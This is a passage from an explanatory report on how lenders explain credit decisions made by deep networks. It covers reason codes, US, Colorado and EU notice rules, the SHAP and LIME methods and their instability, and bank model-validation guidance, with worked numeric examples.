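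The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the amendments, and two other organisations filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A separate May 2026 rule removed the reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report on small-business loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Regulators will therefore find it harder to compare different lenders' reasons.

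Some states are adding their own duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and several other areas. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must give the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The consumer can then ask the company to correct wrong personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output, which could be difficult to supply if the tool is a deep network.

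The Colorado law protects trade secrets and gives no right to correct a prediction or score. A lender's federal notice counts towards the state duty only if it also meets the state's terms. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted detailed rules, including on when a company can decline a request for human review.

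### Points below the maximum

Turner and McBurnett explain that lenders call the stated factors reason codes, and that the codes give the top four reasons why someone did not get the best possible score. To find them, the lender compares each input with its best value and calculates how much the difference cost the applicant. For a model of risk, the loss on input i is

βᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)

where βᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ is the applicant's value and xᵢ* is the best value.

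An applicant scores best with no missed payments, no credit in use and, if the scorecard's top band starts there, ten years at the address. Compared with that, the applicant with one missed payment, 80% of credit in use and four years at the address loses 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 in log-odds on credit use, 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 on the missed payment and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on length of residence. If 20 points double the odds, those losses are about 46, 35 and 17 points. The notice would list credit use, missed payments and length of residence, in that order.

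The three losses add up to 3.4, the gap between this applicant's log-odds of −0.6 and the best possible −4.0. They add up exactly because the effect of each input does not depend on the other inputs.

For the same reason, the applicant can act on each factor separately. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose risk is below 20%, and this applicant's risk is 35.4%. Correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment would reduce it to 14.2%, and paying the balance down to 40% of the limit would reduce it to 19.8%, so either would be enough. Staying at the address for six more years would reduce it only to 23.1%. The lender could put all of this in the letter, although the law requires only the names of the factors.

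The order of the reasons depends on what the applicant is compared with, so it is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. The CFPB describes two methods. One compares the applicant with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with the average for all applicants. Neither uses the best possible values. Lenders may use a different method if it gives substantially similar results.

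Suppose people who barely passed had an average of 0.2 missed payments, 60% of credit in use and five years at the address. Compared with them, our applicant loses 0.96 on the missed payment, 0.4 on credit use and 0.1 on the address. The missed payment is now the main reason. A lender with three inputs can list them all, but with thirty, its choice of method may determine which four the borrower sees.

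Overlapping inputs also distort the ranking. If a scorecard has three inputs about late payments and an applicant loses 0.5 on each, a loss of 0.7 on the age of the oldest account ranks first, even though late payments cost the applicant 1.5 in total. Turner and McBurnett say that, in practice, standard reason codes overstate inputs that move independently, such as the number of months on file, and understate problems that the model measures in several ways. With a scorecard, the lender can fix this by adding up the losses on related inputs before ranking.

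### Did scorecard notices help borrowers?

Modellers in the credit industry tend to think a refused borrower can still be told why. In their slides, Turner and McBurnett argue that reason codes should be logical and help consumers improve their scores, and that consumers are worse off when the codes do not come directly from the model. A borrower who learns that late credit card payments are the problem at least knows where to start. Turner and McBurnett describe how a score responds when its inputs change, but they give no figures on how many refused applicants read the codes, act on them or later get a loan.

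The opposing view is that many notices are too thin or careless to help anyone, and a Massachusetts case supports it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that when employees of Earnest, a student loan company, refused an applicant, they had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and that they chose another reason if the true one was missing. The menu allegedly left out some of the educational inputs that the models used, including the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The document also alleges that Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but that it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without any insight into how it made the decision.

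Earnest denied the allegations and settled for $2.5 million. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the settlement's announcement to 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, so states can still enforce the duty to explain a refusal. The company must now record the inputs and prediction for every application, which would let an auditor check its notices.

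Earnest's model for refinancing loans was originally a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. The company could have calculated the exact reasons for a refusal and, if the allegations are right, often failed to send them. A readable model makes accurate notices possible, but the lender still has to produce them. Even an accurate notice would have been of little use to someone refused because of their college's default rate, which they could not correct or change.

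The duty has had a clearer effect on the models. Turner and McBurnett say the credit industry took the rules to require models with explainable inputs, which is one reason modellers drop inputs with the wrong sign. So the duty may have protected borrowers from some strange scoring rules, even if they never read a notice.

### Reasons from a network with named inputs

To see how this method works in a deep network, we can add the hidden unit from the earlier example. Our applicant's log-odds are then −1.35 and the risk is 20.6%, so the lender still narrowly refuses. The table shows how much the applicant would gain by moving one input at a time to its best value.

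| Input | Loss in the scorecard | Loss with the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit used | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| Missed payments | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Years at address | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total of the three | 3.40 | 1.90 |
| Actual gap from the best score | 3.40 | 2.65 |

The losses no longer add up to the gap. The unit lowers this applicant's score by 0.75 because of the missed payment and the credit use together, and improving either one removes that entire benefit, so the calculation subtracts it twice. Length of residence also moves from third place to second, although its weight has not changed.

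The lender could instead improve the inputs one after another so that the losses add up, but then each input's share depends on the order. Credit use accounts for 0.85 if it comes before the missed payment and 1.6 if it comes after. SHAP values average over all possible orders. This gives each input a single figure, and the figures still add up, but it doesn't make any one answer the true one.

For the borrower, the worse problem is that an accurate reason can be bad advice. The notice still lists credit use first, even though paying the balance down to 50% of the limit would raise this applicant's predicted risk. They would have to pay it down to about 40% to be approved. Disputing an error can also hurt the borrower. The lender would approve someone with two missed payments and 80% of their credit in use, but would refuse the same person if the credit bureau deleted one of the missed payments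 as a mistake.

A real lender would hope to catch such perverse behavior, which boosted trees can also show. But the notice in this example would probably be lawful, because the model scored credit use and the lender need not say how it mattered. A lender can meet the American duty with a deep network as long as the inputs have names. The borrower loses the assurance, which the law never required, that improving the stated factor will improve the score.

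### What a notice could say about a list of purchases

Some deep networks also take a customer's individual transactions as input. Nubank's nuFormer, for example, combines them with a table of named inputs. Suppose an American lender used a similar model to refuse someone credit.

The easiest notice to write would give the reason as "transaction history", but that would be true of almost everyone the lender refused. In a 2023 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB advised that if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped or what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should specify the type of shop or goods.

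Without the circular, lenders have to work from the regulation. Under Appendix C of the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, a lender may not tick the closest reason on a form if it was not the factor actually used. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By that standard, a reason as broad as "transaction history" would be hard to defend.

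At the other extreme, the lender could name individual payments by deleting them from the record one at a time, scoring the applicant again after each deletion and reporting the deletions that helped most. This method would sometimes miss the real cause. Suppose the network adds 1.0 to the log-odds if the history contains any payment to a payday lender, and the applicant made two. Deleting either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so neither would seem to matter, although together they add 1.0.

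Even when the test works, the result might read "card payment of 42.50 at a pharmacy on 3 March". That is specific, and a lender is allowed to give a reason whose connection with credit risk is unclear. The reason would help a borrower whose card someone else had used. Other borrowers can't undo the purchase, and might conclude that they should stop buying medicine with a card.

A description such as "spending rising faster than income" would be much more useful if it were accurate. But nobody programmed the network to compare spending with income, so someone would have to choose the description afterwards. If it only resembled the pattern the network had responded to, the lender would again be ticking the closest reason on the form.

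The same difficulty arises when the inputs to a logistic regression are unnamed numbers from a network, as in Revolut's tests of PRAGMA. The lender could calculate exactly how far below the maximum a borrower scored on each input, but could not put the main reason for the refusal into words.

The lender also could not avoid the problem by drawing its reasons only from the named inputs, because it would have to disclose the payments if they were a principal reason. When a lender combines a scorecard with human judgment, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from whichever part the applicant failed. nuFormer's final layers blend the transactions with the named inputs, so it has no separate parts that an applicant could pass or fail.

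A lender that wants to use raw payments and still give clear reasons would probably do better with a design like Slope's, because a notice could then cite a named forecast. For example, it could say that payments from the business's biggest customer were likely to stop. But Slope feeds its forecasts to boosted trees, so ranking the reasons would involve the same problem with interactions as in the table.

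### What European law requires

A notice that just said "length of residence" would probably not be enough in the European Union. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions, including where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, but in those two cases the company must still let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

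Lenders often buy their scores from credit agencies. An agency could argue that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency had calculated it. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the agency, which has the model.

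The court ruled on what the explanation must contain on 27 February 2025. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

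The borrower has no general right to the formula, and the formula alone would not be an adequate explanation. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the borrower may see. A regulator that received a scorecard could check the explanation against it by hand, but for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, the regulator would have to run tests on the model instead.

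The word "how" makes the European duty harder to meet with a deep network than the American one. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out for any model with named inputs by changing an input and running the model again. In both versions of our example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that using 40% of the limit would have led to approval. In the version with the hidden unit, the lender should add that stopping at 50% would make things worse.

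Telling a refused borrower what would have changed the decision is much harder when the input is a list of payments. The lender would have to invent a different payment history, and a believable one would differ from the real one in many places. If the applicant had not made a certain purchase, for instance, they would have had more money for the rest of the month and might have spent it on something else.

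SmarterArticles also reports on several 2026 papers that doubt whether the right achieves much in practice. A Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. The second criticism matters because borrowers who want to challenge a refusal need to find a mistake in it.

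Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender does not have to disclose the formula, which on its own would probably not be a clear explanation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems.

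## Do after-the-fact explanations restore what was lost?

A lender that uses a deep network can still attach reasons to each decision by running a separate method on the trained model. These post-hoc explanations leave the network unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. They are already common in finance. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the European Banking Authority found that Shapley values were the interpretability tool financial institutions used most.

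### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the model's inputs. The baseline is the person or group the applicant is compared with.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. The value for input i is

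φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For the network with one hidden unit and the same applicant as before, we use the best case (no missed payments, no credit in use and ten years at the address) as the baseline. The applicant and the baseline differ by 2.65 in log-odds, which we divide among the three inputs. The inputs can be changed from their baseline values to the applicant's in six orders, but the division depends only on whether credit use changes before or after missed payments.

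| | Credit used | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use first (3 orders) | 1.600 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 2.650 |
| Missed payments first (3 orders) | 0.850 | 1.200 | 0.600 | 2.650 |
| SHAP value (average) | 1.225 | 0.825 | 0.600 | 2.650 |

The values add up to the whole gap, and a lender could list the three factors in that order on a notice. But if the borrower acts on the first factor by paying the balance down from 80% to 50% of the limit, the network's predicted risk rises from 20.6% to 23.1%, while the scorecard's would fall from 35.4% to 23.1%.

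The arithmetic is correct. But SHAP compared the borrower with someone who uses no credit, and the borrower needed to know what a smaller reduction in credit use would do. If the lender recalculates after the repayment, the SHAP value for credit use falls from 1.225 to 1.0, but the value for missed payments rises from 0.825 to 1.2, even though the borrower has not missed another payment.

Something similar can happen with real credit data. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe a neural network that Equifax trained on 200,000 consumers to predict late payment on subprime car loans. One consumer still owed 98% of the original amount on their instalment loans. With a best-case baseline, SHAP gave this as the top reason for the score, yet the network would have scored the consumer higher if they had owed more.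 The team chose this example while promoting an Equifax product that rules out such reversals, so it shows that the fault occurs but not how often.

### The choice of baseline

SHAP values change with the baseline, as does the order of the reasons from a scorecard. If the baseline is the averages for people who barely passed in the earlier example, missed payments have the largest value, 0.46, and the value for credit use falls to 0.15. If the baseline is the same applicant with 50% of credit in use, the value for credit use is −0.15, which correctly shows that stopping at 50% would be worse. The lender would choose that baseline only if it were already asking what would happen at 50%.

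In practice, the baseline is often a sample of past applicants, and v(S) is the average output when the missing inputs are filled in from each applicant in turn. According to McBurnett and colleagues, comparing a consumer with the average can explain the score without explaining the refusal, since some of the values will be positive and others negative.

Mixing one person's values with another's can also create impossible applicants, such as someone who has been 60 days late but never 30. No such applicant appears in the training data, so the network's output may mean little. An alternative, conditional Shapley values, fills the gaps only with values that fit what is known about the applicant. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with TabPFN, a deep network, so the explanation of one model depends on the predictions of another. Conditional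 values can also give false reasons, because they can be large for completely irrelevant inputs, according to earlier work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

### A simpler model in place of the network

A local surrogate is a readable model that approximates the network's outputs for applicants similar to a given one. The best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one and runs the network on them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with the closest cases counting most. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

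The analyst chooses how close the cases must be, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose only our applicant's credit use varies, while the missed payment and address stay fixed. A straight line fitted to cases spread evenly between 50% and 100% has a slope of −0.5, so using more credit appears to lower the risk. This line matches the network exactly within that range but misses the reversal below 50%. A line fitted to cases between 0% and 100% has a slope of +0.75, so using more credit appears to raise the risk, but the network doesn't have that slope anywhere.

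LIME's random sampling adds more variation. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) applied LIME to a boosted-tree credit model and found that, with badly chosen settings, each run gave a different explanation for the same borrower. With better settings, the explanations were consistent and made financial sense. The paper's stability measures could distinguish the two cases, so an auditor can catch this fault by running LIME several times.

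A surrogate for the whole model is easier to read but usually fits worse. McBurnett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs as one of Equifax's neural networks. Among consumers whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' reasons for a low score differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. This test is strict because even a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference, but some mismatches were serious. For one consumer, the regression's main reason was heavy use of bank cards, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

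### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result. Our applicant, who narrowly missed the 20% cut-off, could have passed by cutting credit use to 40% of the limit, raising it to 88%, or staying at the same address for five more months.

If the search considers only credit use, the smallest change is to borrow more. No lender would want to print that advice, but it is useful to an auditor because it exposes a fault that the SHAP values did not show. Comparing changes in different inputs is harder, because someone has to make up a conversion rate to decide whether five months is a smaller change than eight percentage points of credit use.

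Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values. The borrower can't test a SHAP value by changing anything, so a counterfactual is a better basis for a challenge. But it describes only one alternative, so an applicant aiming for 40% isn't warned about what could happen if they stop at 50%. It also doesn't rank the reasons for the refusal, which an American notice must do. And the lender may have a new model by the time the borrower has paid off the debt.

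### What happens when methods disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Their tests on tabular data used records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants.

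For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods also disagreed when explaining logistic regression, and their disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks, so switching to a network can make an existing problem worse.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. At our applicant's position, the network's slope on credit use is −0.5, while the SHAP value is +1.225. Both are correct, because the slope describes a small change and the SHAP value describes a comparison with someone who has no debt. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that methods that report slopes agreed with each other, as did methods that multiply slopes by input values, but the two groups disagreed strongly.

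In practice, few people choose an explanation method by the question it answers. In a second study, about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

For a borrower, the disagreements matter most when they affect the highest-ranked inputs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model trained on a public set of 32,581 loans. The model combined four boosted-tree models with a neural network. Across the applicants examined, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of the top three. The input ranked first by LIME was eleventh under SHAP. A lender that listed four reasons could therefore give quite different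 notices depending on which method it used.

### Running the same method twice

An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, which means 8 subsets for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Software therefore usually works with a sample of these subsets, and a different sample can give different reasons for the same decision.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much SHAP's explanations of the same prediction vary between runs. In one example, a transformer trained on the German loan data refused an applicant with high confidence. SHAP was run twice on the same network, applicant and prediction. The first run gave the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second gave savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history.

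The team repeated the test on four datasets, two of them about credit, using both tree-based models and neural networks. It ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 people as the baseline, and separately retrained the models, to see how much the explanations changed. Changing the baseline sample tended to matter more on the larger datasets, and retraining on the smaller ones. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

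A lender could fix the sample, and an auditor should probably insist on it, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the notice. But this only hides the variation. Summarising the baseline data into a few typical cases made SHAP more consistent in the study, yet the results could be far from those based on the full data. A larger sample is a better remedy, though Hwang and colleagues report that one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

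SHAP and LIME explanations also tend to become less stable as defaults become rarer. Ballegeer and colleagues took four credit datasets and varied the share of defaulters in the training data from 1% to 30%. At each level, they drew 25 training samples, retrained the models and explained the predictions for the same 300 borrowers. The loss of stability was most pronounced at 1% and 3%.

This happened with all four types of model, including logistic regression, so the weakness is not specific to deep networks. Because the team retrained the models each time, some changes in the explanations must reflect real changes in the models. The finding matters most for lenders with few defaults, where tabular foundation models also had their largest lead in accuracy.

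It is not clear whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. In that study, LIME's values generally varied less than SHAP's, but *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which used a different measure and only tree-based models, found LIME less stable.

### An impossibility theorem

Better sampling can't solve the problem in the one-unit example, because the SHAP values there were already exact. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this limitation applies to any method with two properties. The values must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score for the baseline ("completeness"). And if the model is a sum of separate effects, each input's value must depend only on its own effect ("linearity"). SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the network's slopes along a path from the baseline to the applicant.

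Suppose an auditor uses the values to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the predicted risk. Let p be the chance of a correct answer when the risk would rise, and q the chance when it would fall, each taken for the model that is hardest to judge. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1

and tossing a coin also gives p + q = 1. The proof relies on the fact that the values depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. One can alter the model out there until the applicant's values come out at any chosen number, while leaving its behavior near the applicant untouched.

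Our example shows how this works. Consider the scorecard

z = −3.0 + 0.825m + 1.531u − 0.1y

This scorecard gives our applicant the same risk as the network, 20.6%, and the same three SHAP values. But if the applicant cuts credit use to 50%, the risk falls to 14.1% under the scorecard and rises to 23.1% under the network. An auditor who had only the prediction and the SHAP values could not tell which model the lender was using, or whether the applicant should pay down the debt.

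The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function made of straight pieces, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks but not of scorecards. It also describes the worst case, and SHAP values might still be a useful guide to a network trained on real loans. To test this, the team trained ten networks on each of five tables and three sets of images, then checked whether each method's values predicted the effect of moving an input up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tables, including one of credit applications. The networks were small, but there is little reason to expect SHAP to do better on larger ones.

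Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether paying down debt helps, the auditor can run the model with credit use at 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% and compare the results. The number of runs needed depends on how many inputs change together. Suppose the auditor wants to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the inputs. With ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of finding such an effect. By the same formula, a single input would need only about five runs.

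This gives an auditor with access to the model a good way to check specific claims about it. Borrowers rarely have such access, and even the auditor has to know which questions to ask.

### Foundation models and payment histories

The practical obstacle to explaining tabular foundation models has been speed, since SHAP needs so many predictions. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built a small model that produces its own explanation with each prediction. It calculates a contribution for each input and adds the contributions up to get the score. During training, a penalty pushes the contributions towards Shapley values.

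On 14 datasets with few inputs, the contributions accounted for 96% of the variation in ordinary SHAP values, and the average computing time fell from 610 seconds to 0.06 seconds. Across a wider set of tables, the average AUC was 0.848, the same as for a similar model without explanations. Without the penalty, the contributions accounted for 18% of the variation in SHAP values, although they still added up to the score. So adding up to the score is poor evidence that a model's stated contributions are the right ones.

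Each contribution in a SHAP sum can depend on all the other inputs, so the sum is less like a scorecard than it looks. A model that reproduces SHAP values perfectly will also mislead people about what to do wherever those values do.

Foundation models raise a further problem because they use the lender's past loans as input. Replacing some of those loans could change the explanation for an applicant's result, even if the network's weights and the applicant's details stayed the same. Baesens and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether the explanations reflect the lender's borrowers or patterns from pretraining.

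Networks that use lists of payments are even harder to explain. SHAP fixes one problem with deleting payments one at a time. In the earlier example, where two payments to payday lenders together add 1.0 to the log-odds, it assigns 0.5 to each. But a history of 160 payments has far too many subsets for an exact calculation, and the result could be 160 small numbers.

Text may be the closest comparison, because networks also process it as a sequence of tokens. For a network that sorted news by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists.

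Grouping related inputs may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that values for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that values for groups of inputs can avoid this. A lender could treat all payday-loan payments as one group, and that group would get the full 1.0. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and a poor choice could hide the pattern the network had found.

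### When a rough explanation is enough

Developers can often work with less reliable explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Suppose SHAP values suggest that a credit model relies heavily on a field that staff fill in only after a default. The exact values don't matter, because the developer can remove the field, retrain the model and compare the results. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time, but a borrower who is given a false reason for being refused credit could spend their savings paying off the wrong debt.

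The evidence is also better for this modest use. SHAP and LIME mostly agreed on which ten inputs mattered in Pratama and Tseng's model, though not on their order. The loan's grade and its size relative to income were among the top three inputs in all five component models. Just by plotting one consumer's score as a single input varied, McBurnett and colleagues found that the network wrongly gave higher scores to people with larger overdue debts.

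Even a rough ranking can mislead someone who doesn't know the data. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in Pratama and Tseng's model, but only because the loan grade already reflected it. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood these explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find errors.

Some lenders may want to use a language model to turn the numbers behind an explanation into sentences. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model and checked one case closely. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had increased the risk, although the numbers showed that all three had reduced it. It did not mention the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. One case isn't enough to tell how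 often this happens, but a simple program could have caught all of these errors by comparing the text with the numbers.

All of these uses assume that the developer is honest, because someone with something to hide can make a model's explanations look innocent.

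## How do bank validators test a model they cannot read?

Large banks employ validators to test their important models rather than rely on the developers' account of how they work, and government examiners check how well the validators do this. For fifteen years, American banks and examiners used *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with a shorter document, in which they expect less of banks and give them more freedom to use models that are hard to read.

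### Validating a scorecard under the 2011 guidance

The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with an incentive to find a model's faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to get the model changed. Even a skilled mathematician has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch. The agencies therefore wanted validators who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval.

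A validator starts with the documentation. Under the guidance, it should let people unfamiliar with a model learn how the model operates, what its limitations are and what it assumes. A stranger could recompute any applicant's risk from the three-input scorecard's one-line formula alone. The rest of the documentation would cover choices that the formula doesn't show, such as which past loans the developers used, how late a payment had to be to count as missed, and why they left out income.

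The validator next checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. The validator confirms that missed payments and heavy credit use raise the predicted risk, then tests whether each coefficient could be due to chance. The test divides the coefficient by its standard error, which measures how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of loans to another. If the standard error for missed payments is 0.15, the ratio is 1.2/0.15 = 8. Chance alone would produce a ratio above 1.96 or below -1.96 about one time in twenty. If the standard error for years at the address is 0.06, the ratio is about 1.7, and the validator might ask the developers to defend that input or drop it.

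The agencies also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes the inputs slightly and checks that the output changes by a reasonable amount. They advised changing several inputs at once, because this can reveal unexpected interactions between inputs, which a scorecard does not have.

Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what borrowers later did. Its main form is back-testing, which uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each had a predicted default risk of 10%. The validator expects 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, if the borrowers default independently. About 95% of the time, the count should fall between 81 and 119. The validator would investigate a count of 130, but that count would not prove the scorecard wrong, because many borrowers default together in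 a recession.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, and SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. Validators can also learn from overrides, in which staff reverse the model's decision. If loan officers keep approving people who have just moved for a new job, and those people repay, the scorecard probably gives too much weight to length of residence.

### What changed in April 2026

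The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 together with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most for a deep network.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
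| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate", with continuity and the tracking of fixes as examples of its use |
| Review of the design | Evidence for all modelling choices, and comparison with other theories | Review of theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
| Sensitivity analysis | Recommended, including changes to several inputs at once | Not mentioned by name |
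| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Bought-in models | The bank should require evidence from the vendor | The bank should develop an understanding of the model, though it may not receive the code or data |
| If a bank does not comply | No statement on the consequences | No supervisory criticism |

The 2011 and 2026 texts both cover effective challenge, outcomes analysis and monitoring. The biggest loss for an outside auditor is in documentation. The 2011 text had two paragraphs on it, plus one on validation reports, and its standard was whether someone unfamiliar with the model could understand it. The 2026 text has two sentences on documentation and drops that standard.

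The change to conceptual soundness is easier to defend. A validator who reviews the theory behind a network with 330 million weights can confirm that the developers followed common practice, but will learn little about how the model treats a given borrower. The agencies now accept that other evidence may be more practical, but both alternatives they name are weak.

Benchmarking compares a model's outputs with those of another model. The Federal Reserve and OCC already included it in their 2011 guidance, as a supplement to the review of theory, and warned that a close match could give a bank false comfort. Suppose a new network and the old scorecard make the same decision about 93% of applicants. Any improvement must come from the other 7%, and the comparison can't show which model is right about them. Interpretability measures have the faults described in the previous section, where a sensible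 scorecard and a network that penalised an applicant for paying down debt had identical SHAP values.

Like its replacement, SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, but the agencies wrote it as a list of things banks should do. The replacement mostly describes "sound practice", and the Federal Reserve states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A footnote still allows the agencies to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a network with thin documentation therefore has to connect that problem to such a violation or practice before taking action.

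The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC announced it in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. State regulators have partly filled the gap for smaller banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

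### Is a transformer that scores borrowers "generative"?

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly, but did not define either term. Other AI models remain in scope. A network that a bank trains on its own table of past loans is clearly covered, and TabPFN almost certainly is too, because it returns a prediction rather than new content.

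A model like Nubank's nuFormer would be harder to classify if an American bank used it. Its pretraining resembled a language model's, and a network trained this way could in principle generate plausible future transactions, but the finished model produces only a probability of default. It is generative only if the term refers to how a model is trained rather than how it is used.

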